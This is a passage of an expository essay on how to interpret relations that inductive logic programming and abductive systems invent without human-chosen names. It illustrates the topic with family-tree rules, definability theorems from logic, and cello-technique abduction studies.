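# Interpreting Machine-Invented Predicates Without Human-Supplied Names

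## Invented predicates and what it means to interpret one

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns logical rules from examples. Much of its appeal is that people can read these rules, whereas a trained neural network is a large collection of numbers. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, recommended ILP for scientific work because a theory that scientists cannot follow does little to advance their subject.

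Some of these systems also add relations of their own to the rules. Nobody has named these relations, so the system labels them with placeholders such as inv, inv1 or p1, which mean nothing to someone reading an otherwise plain rule. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* that the problem grows with the number of rules, and that renaming by hand is usually unfeasible because it takes a domain expert. Whether anyone can understand a relation that no person has named depends on what "understand" means, as a very small family tree can show.

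### Learning grandparent from mother and father

A predicate is a symbol for a property or relation that is true or false of given objects. The fact mother(jane, john) uses the predicate mother to record that Jane is John's mother. A rule, or clause, has the form "head :- body", where ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for any object at all:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).
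```

In English: A is a grandparent of B if A is the father of some C and C is the mother of B.

An ILP system starts from three things. The background knowledge *B* holds facts and rules written in predicates that people chose and named. Here it contains only facts about mothers and fathers, among them father(henry, jane), mother(jane, john) and mother(jane, alice). The positive examples *E⁺* are cases where the target relation holds, such as grandparent(henry, john), and the negative examples *E⁻* are cases where it does not, such as grandparent(john, henry). The task is to find a set of rules *H*, the hypothesis, such that

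- *B* ∪ *H* ⊨ *e* for every *e* in *E⁺*, and
- *B* ∪ *H* ⊭ *e* for every *e* in *E⁻*,

where ⊨ means "entails". Real data contain mistakes, so most systems settle for entailing as many positive and as few negative examples as they can.

Suppose the examples include grandparents of all four kinds. A system confined to the vocabulary it was given has to spell out each kind separately, as Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, show (the words after each % are only comments for the reader):

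```
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).   % A is the mother of B's mother
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,B).   % A is the father of B's father
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), father(C,B).   % A is the mother of B's father
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).   % A is the father of B's mother
```

This is correct but clumsy. It has four clauses and twelve literals, a literal being a predicate together with its arguments. A system that can add a predicate finds something shorter:

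```
inv(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv(A,B) :- father(A,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,B).
```

The program now has three clauses and seven literals, and it gives the same answers as the earlier one about who is whose grandparent. The symbol inv is an invented predicate. In *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, Cropper and Morel (2021) define an invented predicate symbol as one that occurs in the hypothesis but not in the background knowledge or the examples.

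Any English speaker will see that inv is the parent relation. Cropper and Dumančić themselves renamed it "parent" after the system had finished its work, and the result looks like a program somebody wrote by hand.

### Why systems invent predicates, and how

The usual reason to invent a predicate is to make the program smaller. Most ILP systems struggle to find large programs, so a predicate that shrinks the program also shortens the search. Smaller programs also tend to need fewer examples and to predict better.

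Reuse gives the largest savings. Cropper and Morel had their system Poppi learn to move a robot a fixed number of squares to the right, given only a predicate for a single step. For sixteen squares, a single clause needs seventeen literals. Poppi could instead invent inv1, defined as four steps to the right, and call it four times, for a total of ten literals. But invention can also slow learning, because every symbol the system may add enlarges the space it has to search. On a task where invention should not help, finding a duplicate in a list, Poppi took 91 seconds on average, while the same system without invention took 48.

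Sometimes the existing vocabulary is too poor to tell examples apart. Athakravi, Broda and Russo (2012), in *Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming*, give a small case with two birds, Alex and Bob. Alex flies and Bob does not, but the background knowledge records only that both are birds, so any rule that lets Alex fly lets Bob fly as well. Adding a new predicate p, with the fact p(alex) and the rule fly(X) :- p(X), separates them, though p has no defining rule, only the single fact that it holds for Alex.

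In *Predicate Invention in Inductive Program Synthesis*, Flener considers invention necessary only when no finite set of rules could define the target without it. The invented predicate is then recursive, meaning that its definition refers to itself. Muggleton and De Raedt cite two relevant theorems. Kleene proved that finitely many rules can capture any theory whose consequences a program could list one by one, provided one may add predicates. Stahl proved that no general procedure can tell whether the original vocabulary would have sufficed. A learner with no restrictions on its language therefore has to rely on rules of thumb to decide when to invent a predicate.

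Cropper and Morel use a looser standard. They call invention necessary if the system can't express a solution without it under its current restrictions, and useful if it makes a smaller solution possible. Flener's standard would class inv as a convenience, but under theirs the answer depends on the system's settings. If programs are limited to three clauses, inv is necessary because the version without it has four.

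The oldest method of invention is inverse resolution, which Muggleton and Buntine (1988) applied to this problem in *Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution*. Resolution is a deductive step that combines two clauses into a third that follows from them, and their method runs this step backwards. For example, given the two grandparent clauses that begin with mother(A,C), one version of the backward step keeps that shared condition, puts a new predicate where the clauses differ, and defines it by two clauses, one for mother and one for father. Their system, CIGOL, then prompted its human teacher to name the new predicate.

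*Meta-interpretive learning of higher-order dyadic datalog* (Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2015) describes Metagol, a system that works from rule templates supplied by the user. The template P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B) has slots for three predicates, and Metagol may fill a slot with a new symbol. When it learned ancestor from facts about mothers and fathers, it introduced p1, which has the same two defining clauses as inv.

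Popper, which Cropper and Morel introduced in *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020), needs no templates. It generates a program, tests it on the examples, and turns each failure into a constraint that rules out other programs bound to fail for the same reason. The original version could not invent predicates. Poppi extends Popper to do this by letting its generator use the symbols inv1, inv2 and so on, as long as each symbol it uses has a defining clause and appears in the body of some clause.

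These searches look for a program that fits the examples, obeys the restrictions on its form and, in some systems, is short. None of them tests whether a new predicate is a concept that anyone would recognise. Athakravi and colleagues used a learner to simplify two rules, for grandfather and grandmother, that shared a pair of conditions. It found the sensible answer, a new predicate standing for the shared pair, but it also returned many others, including new(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y), which merely gives parent a second name. Only the examples guided the search, and they gave no basis for choosing between these two predicates.

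### Abduced relations

Abduction means inferring an assumption that would explain an observation, given what one already knows. In Muggleton and De Raedt's example, an expedition reports a creature called Tweety that has wings and a beak. Birds have wings and beaks, so an ornithologist guesses that Tweety is a bird. The hypothesis is one fact, bird(tweety), about a predicate everybody already had. They describe abduction, as logic programmers use the word, as roughly the special case of ILP in which the hypothesis may contain only facts about particular objects and no general rules. (They also use the word in an older and broader sense, for forming hypotheses of any kind.)

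A system can also abduce a whole relation. Gentili and colleagues describe how Sato and colleagues worked with part of a large database of facts, including films' genres and languages. Sato and colleagues' method looks for a missing relation between genres and languages such that a film has language Z exactly when it has some genre Y and the missing relation links Y to Z. The method represents each known relation as a matrix whose entries mark which pairs are linked, then solves an equation for the unknown matrix. The resulting relation is labelled r2_abd. Gentili and colleagues suggest that it could be read as genre_lang, but add that the user has to supply both the name and the interpretation.

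The important distinction for a reader is whether a predicate has defining clauses, whichever method produced it. The two clauses for inv give a test that a reader can apply to any pair of people, including people who were not in the training data. An abduced relation like r2_abd may be only a list of pairs. The predicate p in the example of the two birds is invented by any definition, but it also lacks a test, because p(alex) records that Alex qualifies without giving a condition for qualifying.

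### Definition, extension, role and name

The definition of inv is easy to confuse with its extension. The definition is the pair of clauses with inv in the head. The extension is the set of pairs inv is true of, which for the three family facts listed earlier is (henry, jane), (jane, john) and (jane, alice). Loading a different family changes the extension but not the definition. Two different definitions can also share an extension. For example, if the records listed only mothers, inv and mother would be true of exactly the same pairs.

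The role of inv is how other rules use it. In the grandparent clause it appears twice, and the second occurrence starts from the person the first one ends with. Metagol's p1 has the same definition but a different role, because it appears in the rules for ancestor.

The program's logic does not depend on the name inv. Renaming it parent throughout leaves the program's answers unchanged, and so does renaming it employer, though that would mislead every reader. Unfolding removes the symbol altogether by replacing each occurrence with the bodies of its two clauses, which gives back the four-clause program. Muggleton and colleagues observe that users cannot supply examples of an invented symbol, because they attach no meaning to it beforehand. The examples here are all about grandparents, so inv gets whatever content it has indirectly.

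### Applying, recognising, and knowing what it stands for

"Interpreting" inv can mean three things, and whether a person must first supply a name may have a different answer for each.

Interpreting an invented predicate can mean applying it correctly to new cases. Using only the two clauses that define inv and the facts about an unfamiliar family, in which mother(mary, tom) holds, a reader can work out that inv(mary, tom) holds too. The robot's inv1 is perhaps a better example, because hardly anyone has a single word for "four squares to the right", yet anybody can follow the instruction.

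Interpreting an invented predicate can mean recognising it, which is matching it to a concept the reader already has and giving its correct public name from background knowledge. Someone who looks at the two clauses and answers "parent" has recognised inv. Recognition depends on the reader as well as on the rules, so measuring it requires trials with readers. A person who had no concept of a parent could apply inv without error and still not recognise it. Recognition can also come from the predicate's role alone, since a reader who saw only the grandparent clause, and not the definition of inv, might well guess "parent".

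Interpreting a predicate can also mean knowing what it stands for in the world. Someone who recognises inv as parent still cannot tell from the clauses whether it includes adoptive parents. The clauses make inv true wherever mother or father is true, so the answer depends on what the people who compiled the records meant by those two words. Any connection inv has to actual families comes through the names people supplied in the background knowledge.

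The predicate p has no such connection. It is true of Alex, and the program gives no reason to apply it to Bob. Bob may be a penguin, have a broken wing, or be six days old. Any of these would fit the examples, and nothing in the program helps a reader choose among them.

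## What a set of rules fixes about an invented predicate without a name

Unlike p, which holds of Alex for no stated reason, inv has clauses that define it, and logic can settle how much those clauses determine. A slightly larger program helps here. From facts about mothers and fathers alone, Metagol learned great-grandparent using two invented predicates, as Muggleton and colleagues report:

```
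ggparent(A,B) :- inv1(A,C), inv2(C,B).
inv1(A,B) :- inv2(A,C), inv2(C,B).
inv2(A,B) :- father(A,B).
inv2(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

Here inv2 corresponds to parent and inv1 to grandparent. Metagol labelled them ggparent_2 and ggparent_1. There is a simple proof that the shorter labels make no difference to the program.

### Renaming

Let σ(*H*) be the hypothesis *H* with a new symbol in place of each invented one. The new symbols must all differ from one another, take the same number of arguments as the old ones, and occur nowhere in *B*, *H* or the examples. Then for every sentence φ in the original vocabulary,

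*B* ∪ *H* ⊨ φ if and only if *B* ∪ σ(*H*) ⊨ φ.

This follows from the definition of entailment. A model of a set of sentences is a collection of objects, with an extension for each predicate, in which all the sentences are true. The set entails φ if φ is true in every one of its models. If we take any model of *B* ∪ *H* and give the extension of inv2 to the new symbol, say parent, we get a model of *B* ∪ σ(*H*) with the same facts about mothers, fathers and great-grandparents. The same step works in the other direction, so if φ is false in some model of one program, it is false in a model of the other.

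The conditions on the new symbols matter. Renaming inv2 to mother turns one of its clauses into mother(A,B) :- father(A,B), which makes every father a mother. Giving inv1 and inv2 the same name, q, turns the second clause into q(A,B) :- q(A,C), q(C,B). Because q can then span any number of generations, it means ancestor, and the program counts grandparents and all more distant ancestors as great-grandparents.

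Written out in full, the Metagol template P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B) begins "there are relations P, Q and R such that, for all A, B and C...". When Metagol puts inv1 in one of the slots, inv1 is just a label for a relation whose existence the template asserts. One could drop the labels and keep the "there are relations" (logicians call the result a Ramsey sentence) without losing any consequence in the original vocabulary. Naming the relation parent would help an English reader but would not change what can be proved.

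### Unfolding

A reader who dislikes nameless predicates can get rid of these two. Replacing inv1 by its definition gives a single clause with three uses of inv2:

```
ggparent(A,B) :- inv2(A,D), inv2(D,C), inv2(C,B).
```

Each use of inv2 can become father or mother, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to finish:

```
ggparent(A,B) :- father(A,D), father(D,C), father(C,B).
ggparent(A,B) :- father(A,D), father(D,C), mother(C,B).
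ggparent(A,B) :- father(A,D), mother(D,C), father(C,B).
ggparent(A,B) :- father(A,D), mother(D,C), mother(C,B).
ggparent(A,B) :- mother(A,D), father(D,C), father(C,B).
ggparent(A,B) :- mother(A,D), father(D,C), mother(C,B).
ggparent(A,B) :- mother(A,D), mother(D,C), father(C,B).
ggparent(A,B) :- mother(A,D), mother(D,C), mother(C,B).
```

Metagol's program has ten literals and this one has thirty-two. Grandparent, which uses the parent relation twice, unfolded into four clauses. In general, if a predicate has *k* defining clauses, a clause that uses it *n* times unfolds into *k*ⁿ clauses. For a chain of *n* parent steps, where *k* is 2, the sizes are as follows.

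| Parent steps | Clauses after unfolding | Literals after unfolding | Literals with one invented predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 192 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11,264 | 15 |

When *k* is 1, as with the robot's inv1, unfolding still leaves only one clause, but a longer one. The clause grows quickly when definitions build on one another. For example, ten clauses with thirty literals in total, each doubling the distance covered by the one before, move the robot 1,024 squares. Unfolding them produces a single clause of 1,025 literals.

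The procedure always ends if no invented predicate depends on itself, directly or through others. The invented predicates can then be listed so that each definition uses only background predicates and inventions earlier in the list, and removed starting from the end. Once no clause calls an invented predicate, its own clauses can be deleted. So in the kind of rules used so far, a non-recursive invention can always be paraphrased exactly in words that people chose, though the paraphrase may be very long. Flener gives the example of a learner that defines granddaughter by inventing daughter. He considers daughter neither necessary nor useful, since it unfolds into "a child who is female", but grants that it is interesting.

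Negation complicates this. Suppose a program has to find people who have children but no sons:

```
inv(X) :- parent(X,Y), male(Y).
daughters_only(X) :- parent(X,Z), not inv(X).
```

The invented predicate inv means "has a son" and isn't recursive. Replacing it with its definition inside the "not" would give the condition that every child Y of X is non-male, and a rule of this form has no way to write "every". Writing not male(Y) in the body would only require one child who isn't male. Cerna and Cropper use this in *Generalisation through Negation and Predicate Invention*, combining negation with invention so that their system NOPI can learn rules with "for every" conditions. inv can still be paraphrased in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", but the rule language needs the extra predicate.

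### Recursive inventions and the least model

Recursion is harder to remove. Stahl, in *On the Utility of Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming*, considers a learner that gets examples of male ancestors, along with facts about who is male and who is whose parent. It might invent a predicate like this:

```
male_ancestor(X,Y) :- male(X), inv(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), inv(Z,Y).
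```

Unfolding inv in the top clause gives one clause for fathers, which is free of inv, and another that still contains it:

```
male_ancestor(X,Y) :- male(X), parent(X,Y).
male_ancestor(X,Y) :- male(X), parent(X,Z), inv(Z,Y).
```

Unfolding again adds a clause for grandfathers and leaves a longer clause that ends in inv. After a hundred rounds, the program has a hundred clauses without inv and one that still contains it. If someone deletes that last clause, the program misses any male ancestor 101 generations back.

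The clauses nevertheless settle which pairs inv is true of in any given family. The method is to start with the known facts, add whatever the rules produce from them, and repeat until nothing new appears. Take five people. Henry is Jane's father, Jane is the mother of John and Alice, and John is Rose's father:

```
parent(henry,jane).    parent(jane,john).    parent(jane,alice).
parent(john,rose).     male(henry).          male(john).
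```

At the start inv is true of nothing. The rounds then go as follows.

| Round | New pairs for inv | How they arise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (henry, jane), (jane, john), (jane, alice), (john, rose) | Each is a parent fact |
| 2 | (henry, john), (henry, alice), (jane, rose) | A parent fact followed by a pair from round 1 |
| 3 | (henry, rose) | Henry is Jane's parent, and round 2 gave (jane, rose) |
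| 4 | none | |

So inv holds for eight of the twenty-five possible pairs. The pairs whose first member is male are (henry, jane), (henry, john), (henry, alice), (henry, rose) and (john, rose). These make up the extension of male_ancestor, which we can work out without using the word "ancestor".

A set of facts that no longer grows under the rules is called a fixpoint, and the one reached from an empty start is the least fixpoint. For rules without negation, it is also the least model, the smallest set of facts that makes all the rules true. Apt and van Emden use this equivalence in *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming* to explain what such programs compute. The rules give conditions under which inv holds but none under which it fails, so a model in which inv and male_ancestor are true of all twenty-five pairs also satisfies every rule. The convention of taking the least model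 excludes that larger model by counting a fact as false unless the rules produce it.

The same convention explains why a predicate's definition can still work when it refers partly to itself. The clause inv(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y) supplies the first pairs. Without it, round 1 would produce none, and inv would be true of nothing.

### Implicit and explicit definitions

Logicians distinguish two ways a theory can define a predicate. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2026) describes both for a first-order theory *T* whose vocabulary is a language *L* plus one further predicate *P*.

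- *T* defines *P* implicitly if any two models of *T* with the same objects and the same extensions for everything in *L* also agree on *P*.
- *T* defines *P* explicitly if there is a formula φ, written in *L* alone, such that *T* entails ∀x (P(x) ↔ φ(x)), where x may stand for several variables.

An explicit definition fixes *P*, so it is also an implicit definition. In 1953 Evert Beth proved the much harder converse, that every implicit definition in first-order logic has a corresponding explicit one.

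*Three classical theorems* gives the ordering of the real numbers as an example. The theory consists of everything true of the real numbers in terms of addition, subtraction, multiplication, 0 and 1, plus the usual axioms for an ordering < that respects arithmetic. None of the ordering axioms gives a test for whether *a* < *b*, but the theory allows only one possible extension for <, so by Beth's theorem a test must exist. One such test is that *a* < *b* exactly when some nonzero *z* satisfies *a* + *z*² = *b*. This works because nonzero squares are positive and every positive real number is a square.

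Padoa's method shows that a theory doesn't define *P* by finding two models of the theory that agree on *L* and differ on *P*. By Beth's theorem, such a pair exists whenever the theory gives no explicit definition of *P*. The clauses for the original inv do not define it if they are read as bare "if" statements. Let grandparent be true of all pairs in both models, and let inv be true of the parent pairs in one and of all pairs in the other. Both models satisfy the program. The clauses become an explicit definition if they are read as a complete list, so that inv(A,B) holds if *and only if* mother(A,B) or father(A,B) does.

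Programs with several inventions need a stronger version of the theorem, which van Benthem also gives. If the facts about mothers and fathers determine the extension of inv1 in every model, even when the models differ on inv2, then some formula using only mother and father defines inv1. inv1 can therefore be paraphrased without mentioning inv2. Beth's theorem doesn't guarantee a short formula, though, and there is no computable bound on the complexity of explicit definitions.

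Recursive inventions mostly fall outside the theorem. Reading the two clauses for ancestor as "if and only if" doesn't always fix the predicate's extension. Suppose the clauses are applied to web pages, with "links to" in place of parent, and that page a links only to itself and page b to nothing. The definition then makes inv(a,b) true if and only if inv(a,b) is true, so either truth value satisfies it. The least model makes inv(a,b) false, but no first-order sentence can express the requirement to take the least model.

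Real families contain no such loops. In a finite family, the "if and only if" reading fixes which pairs inv holds for, since one can start with the people who have no children and work upwards. But no first-order formula using only parent picks out the ancestors in every finite family. This illustrates the limit mentioned in the reference article *Beth definability*, that the theorem fails if only finite models count. A reader can still apply the invented predicate by working through the rules as in the table above.

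### When a new predicate is necessary

Stahl points out in *Predicate Invention in ILP* that a learner with finitely many examples never needs to invent a predicate, because it can return the list of positive examples as its hypothesis. She therefore studies the limiting case, in which the learner gets every fact about the target, possibly infinitely many, and has to produce finitely many rules that yield all the true facts and none of the false ones.

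The theorem of Kleene's that guarantees success comes from a question about axioms. Consider the theory with no predicates except identity that has one axiom for each number *n*, stating that there are at least *n* things. It has infinitely many axioms, and no finite set of sentences in the same vocabulary will replace them. A new two-place predicate R makes three axioms enough:

- nothing bears R to itself;
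- if x bears R to y and y bears R to z, then x bears R to z;
- everything bears R to something.

Any collection that satisfies these rules is infinite, because following R from one thing to the next never ends and never returns to an earlier thing. Conversely, every infinite collection has some R that satisfies them.

Craig and Vaught (1958), in *Finite Axiomatizability using additional predicates*, state Kleene's general result for first-order theories with finitely many non-logical symbols. They call a theory axiomatizable if a mechanical procedure can recognise its axioms. If the language lacks identity, every axiomatizable theory has a finite set of axioms that uses additional predicates. If the language includes identity, the result holds for axiomatizable theories that have only infinite models. In both cases the added axioms are conservative, meaning that they prove nothing new in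 the old vocabulary. Craig and Vaught strengthened the result for theories with only infinite models by showing that one can choose the axioms so that *every* model of the old theory becomes a model of the new one, given suitable extensions for the new predicates.

Also, at least one of the new symbols should take two or more arguments, as Pakhomov and Visser (2017) explain in *On a Question of Krajewski's*. One-place predicates aren't always enough. For example, they fail for the theory of infinitely many things, because no satisfiable sentence built from identity and one-place predicates has only infinite models.

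These theorems don't guarantee that the extra predicates are natural, or even uniquely determined. On the integers, both "less than" and "greater than" satisfy the three axioms for R, so by Padoa's method the theory doesn't define R, even though it needs some such predicate to be finitely axiomatized. Taking the least model doesn't settle what R is, because "everything bears R to something" isn't the kind of rule ILP uses. Pakhomov and Visser also prove that no choice of axioms is the weakest. If a theory has no finite axiomatization of its own and a program can list its theorems, then for any finite conservative extension in a vocabulary with a new predicate of two or more places, there is a strictly weaker extension that is also finite and conservative.

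Kleene's own construction uses predicates that no one would recognise from the subject matter. Zach sketches it in *Finite Axiomatizability of Theories in the Predicate Calculus Using Additional Predicate Symbols*. The new predicates express enough arithmetic to encode sentences as numbers, along with a notion of truth for those sentences. The finite theory then includes the claim that all the old theory's axioms are true. Applied to a theory of families, this would yield predicates about encoded sentences and nothing resembling parent. Stahl adds that the construction introduces new predicates whether or not they are needed, and that it gives a learner no practical method.

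Hazen (2001), in a reply on a logic mailing list, describes Kleene's result as a sort of converse to Craig's theorem. Craig's theorem shows that the old-vocabulary part of any axiomatized theory has axioms in that vocabulary alone, though perhaps infinitely many. For example, unfolding male_ancestor gives an endless series of clauses, one for each generation: father, grandfather, great-grandfather and so on.

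In ILP's own rule language, multiplication is a standard case of need. Let s(X) be the number after X, and suppose the learner has facts about multiplication, with only the symbols 0 and s to work with. It needs a predicate for addition:

```
multiply(0,Y,0).
multiply(s(X),Y,Z) :- multiply(X,Y,W), inv(W,Y,Z).
inv(0,Y,Y).
inv(s(X),Y,s(Z)) :- inv(X,Y,Z).
```

Here inv(W,Y,Z) means that W plus Y is Z, and according to Stahl no program succeeds without some such predicate. This inv is recursive. Any invented predicate that meets Flener's standard of necessity must be recursive, because unfolding would remove a non-recursive one.

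But a recursive invention isn't always necessary, as Stahl's example of male_ancestor shows. She says that for arbitrary people only a new recursive predicate such as ancestor might help. That is right if the bodies of the clauses may contain only parent and male. But if male_ancestor may call itself, two clauses do the job with no invention:

```
male_ancestor(X,Y) :- male(X), parent(X,Y).
male_ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(Z,Y), male_ancestor(X,Z).
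```

Whether a recursive invented predicate is necessary can depend on where the language allows recursion, which a reader can't tell from the predicate's definition alone.

Stahl's main results are about which classes of languages benefit from predicate invention. She calls invention useful for a class if at least one learning problem cannot be solved in a language of that class but can be solved once the learner may add finitely many predicates, with the other restrictions still in force.

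Predicate invention is useful when rules have few or no restrictions. It is also useful in languages that limit the size or shape of clauses, mostly as a way around the limit. If the only permitted form is P(X) :- Q(X), R(X), a rule with three conditions can't be written directly, but a new predicate can stand for two of them. Unfolding usually eliminates such predicates.

Stahl proved that invention is useless for rules without function symbols such as s and with a fixed finite set of constants, because any problem that has a solution with new predicates also has one without them. In the family of five, for example, the longest line of descent, from Henry to Rose, has three steps, so three unfolded clauses capture inv completely. They are no longer enough if Rose has a child. Stahl accepts that a program may need new predicates to work for people outside the data, but she treats this requirement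 as a stricter standard of success. She also mentions that negation makes invention useful again in these languages.

Stahl proved that no general procedure can tell when the existing vocabulary is enough. The proof rests on Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, given any program, whether the set it lists has a particular non-trivial property. In Stahl's proof, the program lists the true facts about the target, and the property is that finitely many rules in the existing vocabulary yield exactly those facts. A language with only finitely many possible hypotheses is an exception, since a learner can try them all.

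Practical systems create such an exception themselves. *Constraints for Predicate Invention* (Wirth and O'Rorke, 1991) describes SIERES, a system that works through a fixed series of patterns for how the conditions in a clause may feed into one another, starting with the simplest. If known predicates supply every condition except the last, SIERES tries to invent a predicate for the last one. It infers examples of the new predicate from the examples of the target, then calls itself to learn a definition. The invented predicate is necessary only in Cropper and Morel's looser sense.

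### Do definitions only pass the question back?

One might object that this only moves the problem, because the clauses explain inv in terms of mother and father, which have no clauses of their own, only names that people chose. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) illustrates this predicament with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads to more Chinese characters, so the search never arrives at what any of them mean. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard, though Harnad notes that people who decipher ancient scripts do something like it, using a language they already know and their experience of the world. He thinks it would be impossible to learn a first language this way.

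The objection is correct about the background predicates, as one can check by removing their names too. If mother and father become b1 and b2, and numbers replace the people, the definition makes inv true wherever b1 or b2 is true, and a reader can still apply it without a mistake. With enough data, the reader might notice that no number has more than one b1 link or more than one b2 link pointing to it and that the links never form a loop, and guess that they represent descent. But a stud book of racehorses could have the same pattern, and the facts would not show whether b1 was the mother or the father.

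In van Benthem's equivalent formulation of implicit definition, any one-to-one matching between two models that preserves the original predicates must also preserve the defined one. If we match each person to a horse so that mothers correspond to dams and fathers to sires, the invented predicate inv carries over exactly. The rules determine how inv relates to mother and father, but no definition of this kind can determine what the whole structure is about, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that.

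But that doesn't mean inv needs a name of its own. In Harnad's proposed solution, elementary symbols get their meaning from the ability to recognise things through the senses. Other symbols get theirs from descriptions that combine existing symbols, in the form "An X is a Y that is Z". On this account, a reader who knows what mothers and fathers are can tell what inv is from its clauses, because they supply the combination.

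Harnad was also asking the harder question of how symbols could mean something to a machine without relying on the meanings people give them. A person reading learned rules can rely on those meanings. For that reader, the dictionary isn't wholly in Chinese, because they already understand the entries for mother and father.

The reply requires each chain of definitions to reach named predicates. The clauses for inv1 reach mother and father through inv2, and the recursive inv reaches parent through its non-recursive clause. But r2_abd, the relation abduced between genres and languages, is a list of pairs and has no such chain.

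## What is left open when a relation is only abduced

An abduced relation like r2_abd comes with a list of the pairs it holds for. Some abductive systems return only a statement that something exists, with a variable in place of its name, as in one example involving a cellist's right arm.

### A missing cause in cello playing

Furukawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2009), in *Discovering Knack by Abductive Reasoning*, describe how one of them struggled for ten years to get a bigger sound from the cello, then found that keeping the right arm close to the body while bowing helped. They wanted to know why, because they think a technique doesn't stick without a convincing explanation.

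They could explain part of it. To play loudly, a cellist bows near the bridge, which holds up the strings. Bowing there takes more energy, so the bow has to move steadily and change direction smoothly. A smooth change takes a flexible wrist. But the armpit is far from the hand, and they doubted that closing it could affect the bow or the wrist directly, so something had to come in between.

Inoue, Furukawa and Kobayashi (2009), in *Abducing Rules with Predicate Invention*, search for the missing step by meta-level abduction. Their method rewrites each rule as a fact about events, so that a system that abduces only facts can find rules too. The fact connected(g,s) means that s directly causes g, and caused(g,s) means that a chain of such links leads from s to g. The definition of caused has the same two clauses as the recursive inv that meant ancestor, with connected in place of parent. With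 shortened names, the researchers' knowledge of cello playing becomes:

```
connected(louder, near_bridge).
connected(near_bridge, steady_bow) or connected(near_bridge, smooth_change).
connected(smooth_change, flexible_wrist).
not connected(louder, arm_close).
not connected(steady_bow, arm_close).
not connected(smooth_change, arm_close).
```

The "or" is correct even though bowing near the bridge takes both a steady bow and a smooth change, because in classical logic "g if both s and t" is equivalent to "g if s, or g if t". The program doesn't determine which of the two links holds, so an explanation must account for both.

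The observation is caused(louder, arm_close). To explain it, the researchers used SOLAR, a theorem prover, which assumes that the observation is false and derives what follows. If it follows that no event X has a certain set of links, then supposing that some X does have them explains the observation. One of the hypotheses SOLAR found was

∃X ( connected(steady_bow, X) ∧ connected(flexible_wrist, X) ∧ connected(X, arm_close) ).

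In English: closing the arm directly causes something, and that something directly causes both a steady bow and a flexible wrist.

SOLAR produced 52 minimal hypotheses, which are explanations that fail if any part is removed. This count depends on how far the system may search, and Inoue et al. and Furukawa et al. give different search limits for the same total. The constraints above also permit an explanation with no unknown, in which closing the arm directly brings the bow near the bridge. And "there is an X" doesn't require a new event, since X could be one already in the diagram.

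Even the role of an unknown can remain open. In *Meta-Level Abduction*, Inoue (2015) considers one cause with two observed effects. A single unknown may produce both effects, two unknowns may produce one each, or one unknown may produce one effect directly and the other through a second unknown.

Inoue also removed links from a published diagram of the proteins that control cell division, to test whether the method would restore them. The method produced four hypotheses when one link was missing and 392 when five were missing. In one test, the two missing links shared a node, and the method restored them only in a general form, in which some X inhibits DNA synthesis and a certain protein complex inhibits X. The hypothesis gives X's position but doesn't identify it, though anyone with the original diagram can look up what X was.

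### Filling in the unknown

Furukawa and colleagues replaced the cellist's X with "increase upper arm impedance" (roughly, making the upper arm resist movement more). Their reasons came from outside the program. The forearm and upper arm lie between the wrist and the armpit. Furukawa had argued in an earlier paper that supple movement in a joint comes from muscles at least two groups further up, which for the wrist points to the upper arm. A stiffer upper arm would also steady the bow, and they inferred from biomechanics that closing the arm produces the stiffness.

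They report no measurements of players' arms. The cellist's experience is evidence that closing the arm makes the sound louder, but all 52 hypotheses explain that equally well, so it is no reason to prefer this reading of X to another.

The paper presents the finished diagram, with upper arm impedance already in it, before it introduces the abduction, whose stated purpose is to complete that diagram. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge that nothing determines in advance what to substitute for X, but say they know that upper arm impedance conveniently explains several things. They describe the resulting three rules as a new finding. It is fairer to say that SOLAR identified where a concept was missing, and the researchers filled it in with one they already had.

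Furukawa and colleagues suggest that a system might narrow the choice if it had facts about what one can observe in a player (such as posture), what the player can control, and how the parts of the body connect. Neighbouring parts affect each other more than distant ones, so a list of adjoining parts would eliminate many candidates. Kobayashi and Furukawa (2009), in *Hypothesis Selection using Domain Theory in Rule Abductive Support for Skills*, built two databases about cello playing for this purpose. The information in them helps a player decide what an undefined node means and also helps to choose between hypotheses. The player still has to do the interpreting, but Furukawa and colleagues see some advantage in that, since good coaches often make athletes work out the answer for themselves.

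Kinjo, Ozaki and colleagues (2013), in *On Skill Acquisition Support by Analogical Rule Abduction*, used analogy to suggest a meaning. They wanted to explain why bending the thumb helps a cellist cross strings quickly. They told the system that the thumb connects to the knuckles in the skeleton of the hand, and that bending the thumb resembles the thumb. One of its six solutions contained an unknown that bending the thumb brings about, that makes quick crossings possible, and that resembles a knuckle. A reader can guess that the unknown is the bending of the other finger joints, but the guess depends on a comparison and a hint that people chose.

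Rival analogies can also suggest different readings. Furukawa, Haraguchi and colleagues (2015), in *On Hypotheses Selection in Analogical Abduction*, tried two analogies on four amateur cellists who were learning to play a run of staccato notes in one bow stroke. One was with chalk that catches on a blackboard and leaves a dashed line, and the other was with skipping a stone across water. Three of the four noticed an improvement with the stone, and none did with the chalk. The researchers suggest that the stone is easier to picture, or that the chalk is the wrong physical model. The players also received somewhat different instructions about their arms and wrists with each analogy, so the trial doesn't show whether the stone is a better explanation or just came with better advice.

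### Solving for an unknown relation

The cello hypothesis leaves a single event unknown. Sato, Inoue and Sakama (2018), in *Abducing Relations in Continuous Spaces*, solve for a whole relation. They start with two known relations, r1 and r3, and look for an r2 such that

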